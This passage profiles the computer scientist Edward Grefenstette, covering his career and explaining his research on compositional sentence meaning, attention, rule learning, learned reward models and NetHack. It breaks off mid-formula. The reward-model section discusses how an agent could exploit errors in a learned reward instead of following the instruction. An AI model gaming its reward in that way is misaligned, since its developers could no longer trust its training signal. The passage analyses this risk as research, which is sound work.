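# Edward Grefenstette: career, research and views on AI

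## Career: from physics and philosophy to Google DeepMind

Edward Grefenstette is a Franco-American computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and language. He is a Director of Research at Google DeepMind and an honorary professor at University College London (UCL). He began with doctoral work at Oxford on the mathematics of sentence meaning. In 2014 he and three colleagues sold a start-up, Dark Blue Labs, to Google within months of founding it. He then worked at DeepMind, Facebook AI Research and the language-model company Cohere before returning to DeepMind. Readers from AI safety are most likely to know him from a 2024 study of debate, an oversight method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge chooses between them.

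A few technical terms recur in his job titles and papers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted to fit data. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

### Sheffield, St Andrews and Oxford

Grefenstette grew up in Tours and Grenoble, France, and in Pittsburgh. He took a BSc in physics and philosophy at the University of Sheffield, then did graduate work in philosophy at the University of St Andrews, mostly on mathematical logic and the foundations of mathematics, with some philosophy of language. In an interview for AIM Research's *Navigating the AI Landscape*, he traced his interest in AI to the philosophy of mind he studied as an undergraduate. He wanted to know what makes humans and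 other species intelligent, found the question very hard to answer directly, and began to wonder whether artificial systems could help. He also changed subject because philosophy offered few jobs.

He arrived at Oxford in 2008 for a master's degree in computer science and stayed for a doctorate. His thesis, *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics* (Balliol College, 2013), is about computing the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Pulman supervised it, with Sadrzadeh providing much of the day-to-day guidance, and Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded it. In the acknowledgements, he also thanks Phil Blunsom, an Oxford computer scientist who soon became his business partner.

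Before he left for industry, Grefenstette worked in Oxford's computer science department and held the Fulford Junior Research Fellowship at Somerville College. He also lectured at Hertford College to students on the university's new joint course in computer science and philosophy.

### Dark Blue Labs and its sale to Google

Grefenstette told AIM Research that he noticed during his doctorate that the methods he and his colleagues were developing looked much like rudimentary neural networks. They set up Dark Blue Labs in 2014 to commercialise the idea, reportedly incorporating it in March. The four founders were Grefenstette and Karl Moritz Hermann, Oxford computer science graduates with recent doctorates, and Blunsom and Nando de Freitas, who were Oxford professors. Grefenstette was chief technology officer, according to the speaker's biography in OxAI Society's *Fireside Chat* (2025).

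The founders of Dark Blue Labs wanted computers to understand ordinary English, French or Chinese. Piedeleu's *Intelligent computers* (2015), a profile of Grefenstette for Balliol's magazine, listed the uses he and his colleagues had in mind: better search engines, better product recommendations and household devices that people could talk to. Google bought the company before any of this reached customers under the company's own name. Reports of takeover talks were circulating by September, and the Financial Times made the deal public on 22 October 2014, the date given in *Professor Blunsom part of collaboration with Google DeepMind* (2014), from Blunsom's college, St Hugh's. Google announced the deal a day later. Datanami's *Machine Learning Gets a Boost from Google* (2014) noted from the company's website that it was still recruiting engineers at that point.

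Google placed the new team at DeepMind, a London start-up it had bought in January that year. At the same time, it bought a second Oxford company, Vision Factory, which Karen Simonyan, Max Jaderberg and Andrew Zisserman had founded to build software that recognises objects, actions and text in images.

Oxford's Department of Computer Science announced in *University of Oxford teams up with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence* that Grefenstette and Hermann would join DeepMind full-time, while Blunsom and de Freitas would split their time between DeepMind and their research at Oxford. Three doctoral students, Misha Denil, Nal Kalchbrenner and Ziyu Wang, went with them. Including the three founders of Vision Factory, the total was ten, which is consistent with Datanami's figure of about ten new employees. DeepMind then had roughly a hundred engineers and researchers.

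Nobody disclosed the price of the companies. Global Venturing's *DeepMind acquires Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factoy* [sic] gave an estimate in the tens of millions of pounds, apparently for both together. The estimate has no named source, but if it is right, Google paid upward of £2 million for each of the ten people. Google made a separate contribution to the University of Oxford, which the university described as "seven-figure", to be split between the departments of computer science and engineering science. It came with a research partnership that included student internships, joint lectures and workshops. The contribution was tied to both start-ups, so not all of it counts as a return on Dark Blue Labs.

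Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, complained that early acquisitions like this one discourage start-ups from building products. If a well-published team can sell itself within a year, its members are rewarded before they find out whether anybody would pay for what they make, and the next team learns that publishing papers is more lucrative than finding customers. Dark Blue Labs fits this pattern closely, as its sale was announced about seven months after its reported incorporation. Piedeleu, who was not criticising such purchases, gave the one-word advice "publish" on how to attract Google's attention, and observed that these purchases were aimed at strong researchers who already worked as a team.

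In the same article, Grefenstette gave his own side, telling Piedeleu that academics have a lot of freedom but struggle to manage a team or get anyone to implement their ideas until they are fairly senior. He said that he and Hermann were not. "We could have waited ten years and missed the boat on research problems," he said. The alternative was to get money and hire people who would speed up the work. He added that universities needed to rethink how they structure their relations with industry, especially in computer science.

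This is a good explanation of why a young researcher would leave a university, but a weaker answer to Huszár. A start-up can also hire engineers with investors' money, and Grefenstette's remarks to Piedeleu do not explain why selling was better than raising investment. Two other facts support Grefenstette's side. Oxford received funding and internships through the deal and kept its professors part-time, which it would not have done if Google had just hired them away. The sale also did not permanently put the founders off commercial work. Two of the four joined Cohere, a much younger company, in 2022, and one of them, Blunsom, was its chief technology officer by June 2026, when it announced a larger London office (Cohere, 2026). But only two founders made that move, eight years after the sale, and the later careers of one set of founders cannot settle Huszár's point about what early sales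 do to start-ups in general.

### DeepMind, Facebook and Cohere

At DeepMind, Grefenstette rose to Staff Research Scientist. He told AIM Research that he had helped establish the laboratory's natural language group and another group on program synthesis and understanding, which involves getting machines to write and interpret computer programs. Blunsom founded the language group and led it from 2014 to 2021, according to the *Phil Blunsom* page of Oxford's Department of Computer Science. During these years, Grefenstette studied how neural networks can reason, handle logic and learn programs.

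By Grefenstette's count, DeepMind grew from 80 employees to more than 1,000 during his four years there. He said that such rapid growth can make it hard for individual voices to be heard, and that it changes a workplace's culture. The interview describes him as drawn to small organisations and early-stage ventures, but does not explicitly give DeepMind's growth as his reason for leaving.

The months of the move are less certain than the order of events. AI Tool Guru's directory entry *Edward Grefenstette*, a weak source, dates his departure from DeepMind to November 2018 and his start at Facebook AI Research to January 2019. The second date is at least plausible, since he was introduced as a Facebook research scientist at a talk in Cambridge on 21 February 2019. The abstract for that talk, *Teaching Artificial Agents to Understand Language by Modelling Reward* (2019), also refers to his time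 at DeepMind in the past tense.

He had thought about founding another company, but Facebook (now Meta) offered him the chance to help start a small research laboratory in London and build it up inside a large firm. He became its area lead for reinforcement learning and stayed for about three years.

Grefenstette next joined Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and had opened its platform to the public only in November 2021. Cohere's newsroom dates the post "Announcing Cohere London" to 11 May 2022. According to Plushcap's summary of the post, chief executive Aidan Gomez introduced Blunsom as Chief Scientist and Grefenstette as Head of Machine Learning. Blunsom was to direct research with products in mind while keeping his ties to Oxford. Grefenstette was to run the core machine learning teams and improve what the platform could do. Either man may have started work somewhat before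 or after the announcement.

While he held the post, a test version of Cohere's Command model ranked first among 36 language models on HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford University. The comparison did not include OpenAI's GPT-4, which had just come out.

Grefenstette was still Head of Machine Learning at Cohere when he spoke to AIM Research, some time after GPT-4 was released in March 2023. On 12 September 2023 he posted on Bluesky that "we're hiring" research scientists and engineers, with links to vacancies at DeepMind. So he returned to DeepMind between that spring and early September, at most sixteen months after Cohere announced his arrival. The vacancies were for work on assistants that act with increasing autonomy, and in March and July 2025 he advertised more research jobs on the same subject in London.

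The OxAI Society, an Oxford student group, introduced him as Director of Research at Google DeepMind when he spoke there on 14 November 2025, and his July 2026 profile listed the same post. The leadership of Google's AI division changed the following month. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was moving from chief executive to chairman, and that the chief scientist Jeff Dean was leaving with several colleagues to start a company. Nothing public indicates that Grefenstette's post changed.

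### University College London and Tim Rocktäschel

Grefenstette has held a university affiliation through most of this period. He was an honorary associate professor at UCL by the time of the Cambridge talk in February 2019, and he is now an honorary professor. Researchers hold honorary posts of this kind alongside a main job elsewhere, which in his case has always been in industry.

In older biographies he connects the post with the UCL DARK Lab (Deciding, Acting, and Reasoning with Knowledge), a reinforcement learning group within UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence. The lab's website describes an interest in complex, open-ended environments, where an agent keeps meeting new situations, has no dependable reward to learn from and often has to set its own curriculum. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing new and learnable tasks or solutions instead of finishing one fixed task.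 Tim Rocktäschel, a professor of artificial intelligence at UCL, leads the lab. In December 2025 its faculty list included Grefenstette as honorary professor, and Roberta Raileanu and Jack Parker-Holder as honorary lecturers.

His July 2026 profile lists "BOLD Lab" where older biographies list DARK. BOLD is the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab, a joint venture of Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London that the University of Oxford (2026) announced on 22 June. According to Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, it has £30 million in government funding, half of what the EPSRC is spending on two new AI laboratories over six years. Jakob Foerster of Oxford leads it. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a recruitment notice for up to twelve research fellows, names four other leaders, including Rocktäschel but not Grefenstette, so Grefenstette seems to be a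 member of BOLD but not one of its leaders.

BOLD is probably not a new name for DARK. Rocktäschel's London Tech Week speaker biography, *Tim Rocktaschel*, still listed him as principal investigator of the DARK Lab in June 2026, the month Oxford announced BOLD.

Of Grefenstette's colleagues, Rocktäschel has had the most similar career. Both have lectured at Hertford College. Both worked on reinforcement learning at Facebook's London laboratory, where Rocktäschel managed the team, and both then became directors at Google DeepMind, with Rocktäschel leading its open-endedness team. ML Anthology's *Grefenstette, Edward* lists 54 publications. Rocktäschel co-wrote the first three listed, which are from 2024 and 2025 and include the debate study.

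Grefenstette and Rocktäschel no longer work at the same company. Rocktäschel's London Tech Week biography listed Google DeepMind among his former employers, and his July 2026 profile says he works at Recursive Superintelligence. He remains a professor at UCL.

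## Doctoral work: computing the meaning of a sentence from its words

Grefenstette's doctoral research tried to join two ways of describing meaning. Formal semantics, which owes most to the logician Richard Montague, translates a sentence into a logical formula. It is compositional, in that the meaning of a sentence follows from the meanings of its words and the way they combine. But a formula can only be true or false of some situation, which somebody has to supply by hand, and it does not measure how close two sentences are in meaning.

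Distributional semantics starts from text instead. It represents a word's meaning as a vector (a list of numbers) built from the contexts in which the word occurs. In a toy example from Grefenstette's thesis, "dog" appears in the same sentence as "furry" twice, "pet" twice and "stroke" once, so its vector is [2, 2, 1]. The vector for "cat" is [3, 1, 0], and the vector for "snake" is [0, 2, 2]. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. It is 0.84 for dog and cat, and 0.71 for dog and snake.

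Counting contexts does not work for whole sentences, because most sentences occur only once in any collection of text. A sentence's vector therefore has to be computed from the vectors of its words. The simplest methods are to add the word vectors or multiply them entry by entry, but both ignore word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Both methods also get worse as sentences get longer, because addition keeps every sense of every word, while multiplication sets an entry to zero if it is zero for any word.

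The tensor product, written ⊗ and also called the Kronecker product when applied to vectors, does preserve word order. It multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a grid. The result grows exponentially with sentence length. With 2,000 context words, a typical number, a three-word sentence needs eight billion numbers and a four-word sentence needs 16 trillion. Sentences of different lengths also produce objects of different sizes, so they can't be compared directly.

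### Letting grammar combine the words

*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) proposed using grammar to decide how word vectors combine. The framework is known as DisCoCat, short for "distributional compositional categorical". Grefenstette was not one of its inventors, though they thank him for discussions.

DisCoCat uses a kind of grammar, devised by the mathematician Joachim Lambek, in which every word has a type. A noun has type n and a complete sentence has type s. A transitive verb has type nʳ s nˡ, which means that it combines with a noun on its left and another on its right to form a sentence. "Cats like milk" has the types n (nʳ s nˡ) n. The n of "cats" cancels with nʳ, the n of "milk" cancels with nˡ, and only s remains, so the sentence is grammatical.

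The link to vectors comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures through the maps between them. Lambek's grammars have the same abstract structure as vector spaces, so every cancellation in the grammar corresponds to taking an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.

In the full framework, nouns are vectors and a transitive verb is a three-way array of numbers, with one axis each for the subject, the object and the resulting sentence. Cancelling the types means applying the array to the subject and object vectors, which produces a sentence vector. This avoids computing the enormous tensor product of all the words. In principle, all sentences end up in one space, where their vectors can be compared.

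This left open what the sentence space should be and where the numbers in a verb should come from. Coecke and colleagues had used hand-written vectors in their examples. Grefenstette contributed a way to learn the numbers from a corpus, and a series of tests. He also extended the framework to other grammars, including the context-free grammars used in computer science. He did this with functors, which are mappings between categories that preserve their structure.

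### Learning a verb from its subjects and objects

One way to learn the verb "chase" would be to count how often each subject chases each object. But if the corpus contains "the hound hunted the wild cat" and never "the dog chases the cat", the count for dog and cat is zero. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011), in *Experimental Support for a Categorical Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning*, avoided this by working with the vectors of the subjects and objects. For each occurrence of a verb, they took the tensor product of its subject and object vectors, then added up the results:

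verb = Σ (subject ⊗ object)

This gives a matrix. Its rows stand for context words of the subject, its columns stand for context words of the object, and each entry measures how strongly the verb has linked the two. A matrix is enough, in place of the three-way array, because Grefenstette chose a sentence space whose dimensions are also pairs of context words. With that choice almost all of the array is zero, and the matrix holds everything else. The rule for building a sentence then becomes

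sentence = verb ⊙ (subject ⊗ object)

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

Their worked example is the verb "show", in a corpus where it occurs twice, as "table show result" and "map show location". These are the noun weights for two of the context words:

| Context word | table | result | map | location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | 6.6 | 7 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| room | 27 | 0.99 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

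The (far, far) entry for "show" is 6.6 × 7 + 5.6 × 5.9 = 79.24. The (room, far) entry is 27 × 7 + 7.4 × 5.9 = 232.66, while (far, room) is only 47.41. These two differ mainly because the subject "table" occurs near "room" much more often than "result" does.

Grefenstette then computes "master shows dog" in the thesis. "Master" has weights of 4.3 for "far" and 9.1 for "room", and "dog" has 5.5 and 7.6. The (room, far) entry of the sentence is therefore 232.66 × 9.1 × 5.5, or about 11,645. Swapping the two nouns changes it to 232.66 × 7.6 × 4.3, or about 7,603. The two sentences get different vectors, whereas adding or multiplying their word vectors would give both the same one.

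### Tests against human judgement

The tests use ambiguous verbs such as "glow", which means something like "beam" when a face glows and "burn" when a fire does. A good model should therefore rate "face glow" as closer to "face beam" than to "face burn". People rated the similarity of pairs like these from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the ranking from these ratings with the model's using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

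The first test, with intransitive verbs, came from Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata. Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh built the second from ten transitive verbs, giving 200 sentence pairs such as "the system met the criterion" and "the system satisfied the criterion". Twenty-five people, whom Grefenstette describes as friends, rated the pairs. For a third test, in his thesis, he added adjectives to the nouns and recruited raters online. He kept the 50 who gave high scores to pairs of identical sentences.

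| Model (ρ with human ratings) | Intransitive | Transitive | With adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb alone | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Addition | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Learned verb matrix | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Kronecker model | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

*The last column gives the best score for each verb rule across the ways of combining adjectives with nouns.*

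The tie on intransitive verbs is unsurprising because, when a verb has only one argument, the DisCoCat rule reduces to entry-by-entry multiplication, and the models differ only in how they learn the verb. Mitchell and Lapata also had a hybrid model that scored 0.19, but Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh left it out because it needed tuning and its lead over multiplication was not statistically significant.

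On transitive verbs, the learned matrix's ranking correlated with the human ranking at ρ = 0.21, compared with 0.17 for multiplication. Both correlations are small, since a ρ of 0.21 means the model's ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the human ranking. Agreement between human raters was 0.62. Ignoring the subject and object still gave 0.16.

Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh took the rise from 0.17 to 0.21 as a sign that their method does better as sentences become more complex. This seems generous, because the transitive test may just have been easier. The score for the verb alone doubled between the two tests, and human agreement rose from 0.40 to 0.62. The learned matrix's lead over the verb alone shrank from 0.09 to 0.05.

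The Kronecker model is a bigger problem for the learning rule. In a follow-up paper, *Experimenting with Transitive Verbs in a DisCoCat*, Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh (2011) built a verb matrix without using the verb's subjects and objects, by taking the tensor product of the verb's ordinary word vector with itself. This scored 0.28, which they called surprising. The algebra in the thesis partly explains the result. The model is equivalent to multiplying the verb into the subject and the object separately, then taking the tensor product of the two results, so it is in effect the old multiplication model with a little grammar added.

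The learned matrix did worse on sentences with adjectives. It scored 0.19, just below the verb alone, while a simple mixture of addition and multiplication scored 0.24. Grefenstette concludes that both of his models beat all their rivals in every experiment but the first. His own figures support this for the Kronecker model but not for the learned matrix.

The tests also don't match the original problem. Within each pair only the verb changes, so a model can do well without being able to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

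### From fixed rules to learned ones

Some of the framework's limits were mathematical. If sentence vectors stand for true and false, a matrix that swaps the two works as "not", and similar arrays handle "and" and "or". "All" is harder because every operation in DisCoCat is linear, and a linear operation always turns a vector of zeros into a vector of zeros. If there are no unicorns, the vector for the set of unicorns is all zeros, so a linear operation would return zeros for "all unicorns are white" instead of the vector for "true", which is the correct answer in logic. When the entries of a sentence vector stand for pairs of context words, it is unclear how even "not" should change them. Grefenstette suggested that researchers might have to rethink what sentence vectors represent.

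Sparse data was a practical difficulty. Noun vectors contain many zeros, so when Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh multiplied across a verb's occurrences instead of adding, most of the verb matrices came out empty.

The learned model also used the same multiplication for every kind of word. This may not suit an adjective like "red". A red ball is a ball that is also red, so a model might describe it better by adding information than by filtering it. Grefenstette left open how a model should choose the operation for each type of word.

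Grefenstette next worked on learning more of the composition from data. In *Multi-Step Regression Learning for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2013), he, Dinu, Yao-Zhong Zhang, Sadrzadeh and Marco Baroni built on a method that Baroni had developed with Roberto Zamparelli for adjectives. For an intransitive verb such as "sing", they treated "mom sings" as a single word and built its vector from the contexts around it. They did the same for other subjects, then used regression to find the matrix that best turns each subject's vector into the vector for its phrase, such as "mom" into "mom sings" and "child" into "child sings".

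Learning a transitive verb takes two steps. The first fits a matrix for each verb phrase, such as "eat meat" or "eat pie", that turns the subject's vector into a vector for the sentence. The second fits a three-way array for "eat" that turns the vector for "meat" into the matrix for "eat meat". Sentences with and without an object now have vectors of the same size, so "kids sing" can be compared with "kids sing songs". The sentence space chosen in 2011 did not allow this, although the framework was meant to put all sentences in a common space.

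Regression scored 0.32 on the transitive test, against 0.25 for the Kronecker model and 0.23 for multiplication. Part of that lead came from compressing the vectors with a method that produces negative numbers, which the multiplying models cannot sensibly use. When all the models used the same compression, regression scored 0.29. The team could not run the 2011 learned matrix efficiently on their larger corpus of 2.8 billion words, so they did not compare regression with it directly.

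The new method also suffered from sparse data. It needs context vectors for short sentences, which are rare even in a corpus of that size, and each verb-phrase matrix had only about 15 training examples on average. Grefenstette and colleagues acknowledged that the Kronecker model's good results might be largely due to the test, in which only the verbs change.

Grefenstette then gave up the hand-built grammar too, in work with Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014) describes a neural network that slides small filters along a sentence, each responding to a short run of neighbouring words. A pooling step keeps the strongest responses in their original order, in a number that depends on the sentence's length. Further layers repeat the process on what remains, so a narrow filter high in the network can relate phrases that are far apart.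 The result is somewhat like a parse tree, but the network learns this structure, and it need not follow syntax.

*Deep Learning applied to NLP* (2017), a survey, summarises four tests of this network. In the first two, the network judged whether film reviews were favourable and beat the other approaches. In the third it sorted questions into six types, and in the fourth it judged the sentiment of Twitter posts after training on 1.6 million automatically labelled tweets. These tests score correct labels, whereas DisCoCat was tested on similarity ratings, so they cannot settle which represents meaning better. Between 2011 and 2014, Grefenstette had moved from a model in which grammar fixed the rule of composition in advance to one in which training determined nearly all of it.

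### What became of DisCoCat

Other researchers continued to work on the framework. *Compositional Distributional Cognition* (2016) cites attempts to handle ambiguity and degrees of entailment, some of which use density matrices, a tool from quantum physics. *The Mathematics of Text Structure* (2019) still cites Grefenstette's thesis and the 2011 experiments.

DisCoCat borrowed its category theory from work on quantum information. Coecke has since taken the connection further with quantum natural language processing, which aims to run this kind of sentence composition on quantum computers. In his thesis, Grefenstette called the connection between quantum mechanics and language "one of loose analogy, at best". In his view, both involve information passing between things in uncertain states, so the same mathematics can serve both without any deeper link.

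He discussed his doctoral research again in interviews while he was at Cohere. The show notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *#103* (2023) link to Coecke's slides on quantum language processing. The Gradient's *Ed Grefenstette* covers his thesis, Wittgenstein's later philosophy, whether parse trees can be recovered from language models, and how the 2014 network relates to attention, which lets current language models weigh different words in a text.

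## Research at DeepMind and Facebook: reasoning, rewards and exploration

Up to 2014, Grefenstette's models computed a vector for each sentence independently of any other. This makes it harder to compare two sentences, because everything relevant in each has to fit into its vector before the comparison starts. In *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (2015), Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues built a network that compares the sentences while it is still reading.

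### Comparing two sentences word by word

The network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

It uses two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process words in order and carry a memory from each word to the next. One reads the premise and produces a vector at every word. The other starts from the first one's final memory and reads the hypothesis. At each word of the hypothesis, an attention step scores every word of the premise, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the premise vectors. That average feeds into the attention step for the next word, and the last average, together with the last output of the hypothesis LSTM, determines the label. In one example, the network puts the weight for "trashcan" in the hypothesis on "garbage can"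 in the premise.

Rocktäschel and colleagues tested the network on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a large collection of sentence pairs from human annotators.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Earlier LSTM with separate sentence vectors | 77.6% |
| Classifier with hand-designed features | 78.2% |
| Two LSTMs in sequence, no attention | 80.9% |
| Attention from the last word of the hypothesis only | 82.3% |
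| Attention from every word of the hypothesis | 83.5% |

Attention accounts for less than half of the 5.9-point gain over the earlier LSTM. Reading the hypothesis in light of the premise had already added 3.3 points, though some of that may come from a different choice of word vectors.

When the two sentences are unrelated, the attention tends to fall on function words, which carry little meaning. The paper's pictures of attention weights are also weaker evidence of reasoning than they look. Rocktäschel and colleagues picked the examples by hand from small random samples, and they warn that the network can bypass attention, because the label also depends on the hypothesis LSTM's own output. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention without an LSTM and have made this design obsolete.

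### Learning readable rules from noisy examples

Attention weights hint at what a network is doing, but people can't check them as they would a rule. Inductive logic programming produces rules. It starts from background facts and examples where a statement is true or false, and searches for logical rules that fit them all. Because the fit must be perfect, one wrong label can stop it from finding the intended rule. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), Evans and Grefenstette made the search tolerant of errors by training it like a neural network.

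One of their tasks is to learn which numbers are even. The background facts are that 0 is zero and that each number up to 10 follows the one before it. The researcher also supplies a template that sets how many extra variables a rule may contain and whether it may use predicates that the system invents.

The system first generates every rule that fits the template. It defines each predicate by two rules, so it gives a weight to every possible pair. In a small worked problem, with 8 candidates for one rule and 58 for the other, there are 464 pairs. Training adjusts the weights to find the right pair.

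Ordinary logical inference makes the weights hard to train, because a statement is either true or false and a slight change in a weight usually changes nothing. Evans and Grefenstette therefore gave every statement a value between 0 and 1 and replaced "and" with multiplication. For example, under the rule that r(X, Y) holds if p(X, Z) and q(Z, Y) both hold, if p(a, b) has the value 0.9 and q(b, b) has the value 0.8, then r(a, b) gets the value 0.72. If several choices of Z work, the system uses the largest product. It applies every pair of rules, averages the conclusions according to the weights, merges them with its earlier conclusions, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. It then compares its conclusions with the labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

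At the end, the researcher reads off the rules with the highest weights. One solution for even numbers was:

even(X) ← zero(X)

even(X) ← even(Y), pred(Y, X)

pred(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)

The arrow means "if", and succ(X, Z) means that Z comes straight after X. The system invented "pred", which holds when the second number is two more than the first. Under these rules, zero is even, and so is any number two above an even number. The training examples stopped at 10, but the rules are correct for numbers of any size.

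The system does not always find such rules. It solved this task from 48.5% of random starting weights, and a harder one, divisibility by three, from only 10%. Evans and Grefenstette suggest running it many times and keeping the run that fits the training data best. This is safer than it would be for an ordinary neural network, because the system can only express general rules and cannot memorise individual cases. However, the repeated runs multiply the computation required.

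To test tolerance to errors, they swapped some of the labels in six tasks. With 5% of labels wrong, the test error was zero to three decimal places on all six. With 10% wrong, it was still zero on four, and 0.005 and 0.065 on the other two. With 20% wrong, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.171.

Memory is the main obstacle to using the method on anything large. The biggest item is roughly

3 × (possible statements) × (objects) × (pairs of rules)

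and the number of possible statements itself grows with the square of the number of objects. Memory use therefore grows with the cube. For the problem with 464 pairs, which has two predicates, the formula gives about 184,000 numbers for 4 objects and about 2.8 billion for 100. Evans and Grefenstette had to exclude predicates with more than two arguments, and they did not attempt the larger standard datasets. They had first tried a cheaper version with one weight per rule instead of one per pair, but it got stuck on the harder tasks.

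Later systems have addressed some of these limits. *ANDRE* (Sharifi, Wei and Fallah, 2026) uses no rule templates and handles "and" and "or" with a form of attention. It runs on large knowledge bases, and with moderate label noise it recovers rules much better than existing differentiable methods.

### Learning what an instruction asks for

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually has to write the reward as a program. For the instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks", the program would need to recognise an L in any position and orientation and ignore any blue blocks. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) replaced this program with a reward model, a learned function that scores an agent's behaviour. Grefenstette co-wrote the paper, as did Jan Leike, who had also co-written a 2017 paper on training agents from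 human preferences.

Their agent moves coloured blocks around a 5 × 5 grid. The reward model takes an instruction and a picture of the grid, and estimates the probability that the grid satisfies the instruction. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the estimate is above 0.5 and nothing otherwise.

The reward model learns at the same time as the agent, from examples of success and failure. The successes come from a fixed dataset of instructions paired with finished grids. The model treats the agent's own grids as failures, which is a safe assumption early in training, when the agent nearly always fails. But as the agent improves, more of these "failures" are correct, and the reward model starts learning to reject right answers. To fix this, Bahdanau and colleagues ranked the agent's grids by score and discarded the top ones as probably correct. Discarding the top 75% worked best.

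The first task had 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent with access to the true reward reached 99.9%, but only with the help of an extra training task. When the researchers held out a tenth of the instructions for testing, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. However, it succeeded only 60% of the time when it had 8,000 finished grids as examples, and the best results required more than 100,000.

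Nobody wrote a reward program for the second task, arranging blocks into shapes. People judged 200 final grids and found 58% of them correct. The agent's success rate was 92% with four blocks on the grid but fell to 24% with eight, mostly because the spare blocks got in its way.

An agent trained like this maximises the reward model's score, which only approximates whether it followed the instruction. Suppose the reward model gives 0.6 to a grid where the red circle is beside the blue square instead of above it. The agent then receives as much reward as it would for the right answer, so it gains nothing by moving the circle. Training the two together offers some protection, because the wrong grid joins the pool of failures and the reward model can learn to reject it. But the discarding step weakens this protection by removing the agent's highest-scoring grids from that pool, which would include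 a convincing wrong answer.

The protection disappears if the reward model stops learning. Bahdanau and colleagues froze the reward model after making red squares immovable, a change that cut the agent's success on instructions involving them from 98% to 52%. Further training against the frozen model raised success to 69.3%, so any errors in its scores did not stop the agent from improving.

The researchers did not test whether an agent would seek out errors in the scores, but there were many to exploit. The reward model's false-positive rate was between 20% and 50% in the first 20 million steps. They suspect that these mistakes helped by giving the agent some easy rewards early in training. That is plausible in a small grid where the reward model soon becomes accurate, but less reassuring where the reward model stays wrong and the agent keeps getting better at finding its errors. Whether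 agents seek out such errors matters more now than it did in 2018, because learned reward models are now commonly used to train language models.

### NetHack as a test of generalisation

At Facebook, Grefenstette worked on a much larger environment. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) turned NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, into a testbed for reinforcement learning. The player must descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and then escape. Each turn, the agent receives the map as a grid of symbols, along with its character's statistics and the game's messages, and picks one of up to 93 actions.

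Many earlier test games were the same every time, so an agent could do well by memorising them. Go-Explore, then the best method on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, memorised sequences of actions that led back to places it had visited. NetHack randomly generates a new dungeon for each game, so a memorised route is useless in the next one. An agent has to learn what works in any dungeon, such as kicking in a locked door.

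Küttler and colleagues checked this by training agents on limited sets of seeds and testing them on 100 others. Agents trained on few seeds did well on those seeds but badly on new ones. The gap was small only with 1,000 or more training seeds.

After a billion steps of training, agents playing NetHack as a monk averaged 748 points, those playing a valkyrie 573, a wizard 314 and a tourist 11. Humans who win score anywhere from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. Score is an imperfect measure, since an expert can win while deliberately keeping it low. The researchers would count NetHack as solved only when agents can win ten games in a row, with random characters and unseen seeds. In 2020 they thought this was out of reach for the foreseeable future.

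Later papers also used NetHack. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) describes a toolkit for building small, separate tasks from the game's monsters and objects, because the full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning methods of the time. *Dungeons and Data* (2022) describes a contest at the NeurIPS 2021 conference in which hand-written programs beat trained agents. *BALROG* (2024) uses NetHack to test language models. According to the paper, agents that learn from scratch struggle because rewards are rare, games are very long and partly random, and it is hard to work out which action earned a reward. The scores from 2020 are a historical baseline and don't show how well current agents play.

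### Choosing which levels to replay

An agent training on randomly generated levels learns little from those it has mastered or those that are far too hard. The usual practice was nonetheless to pick levels uniformly at random. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) proposed returning more often to the levels where the agent still seems able to learn.

Their measure uses the agent's own predictions. At each step t, the agent has an estimate V of the reward still to come. The temporal-difference error δ measures how far the next step departs from that estimate:

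δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here r is the reward, s is the state of the game and γ discounts later rewards. The idea of using this error to decide what to learn from was not new. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) treats it as a measure of how surprising a step is, and uses it to choose which stored experiences to learn from again. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose which levels to play again, which produces fresh experience. A level's score is

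score = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ₌ₜ…ₜₒ ₑₙ𝒹 (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |

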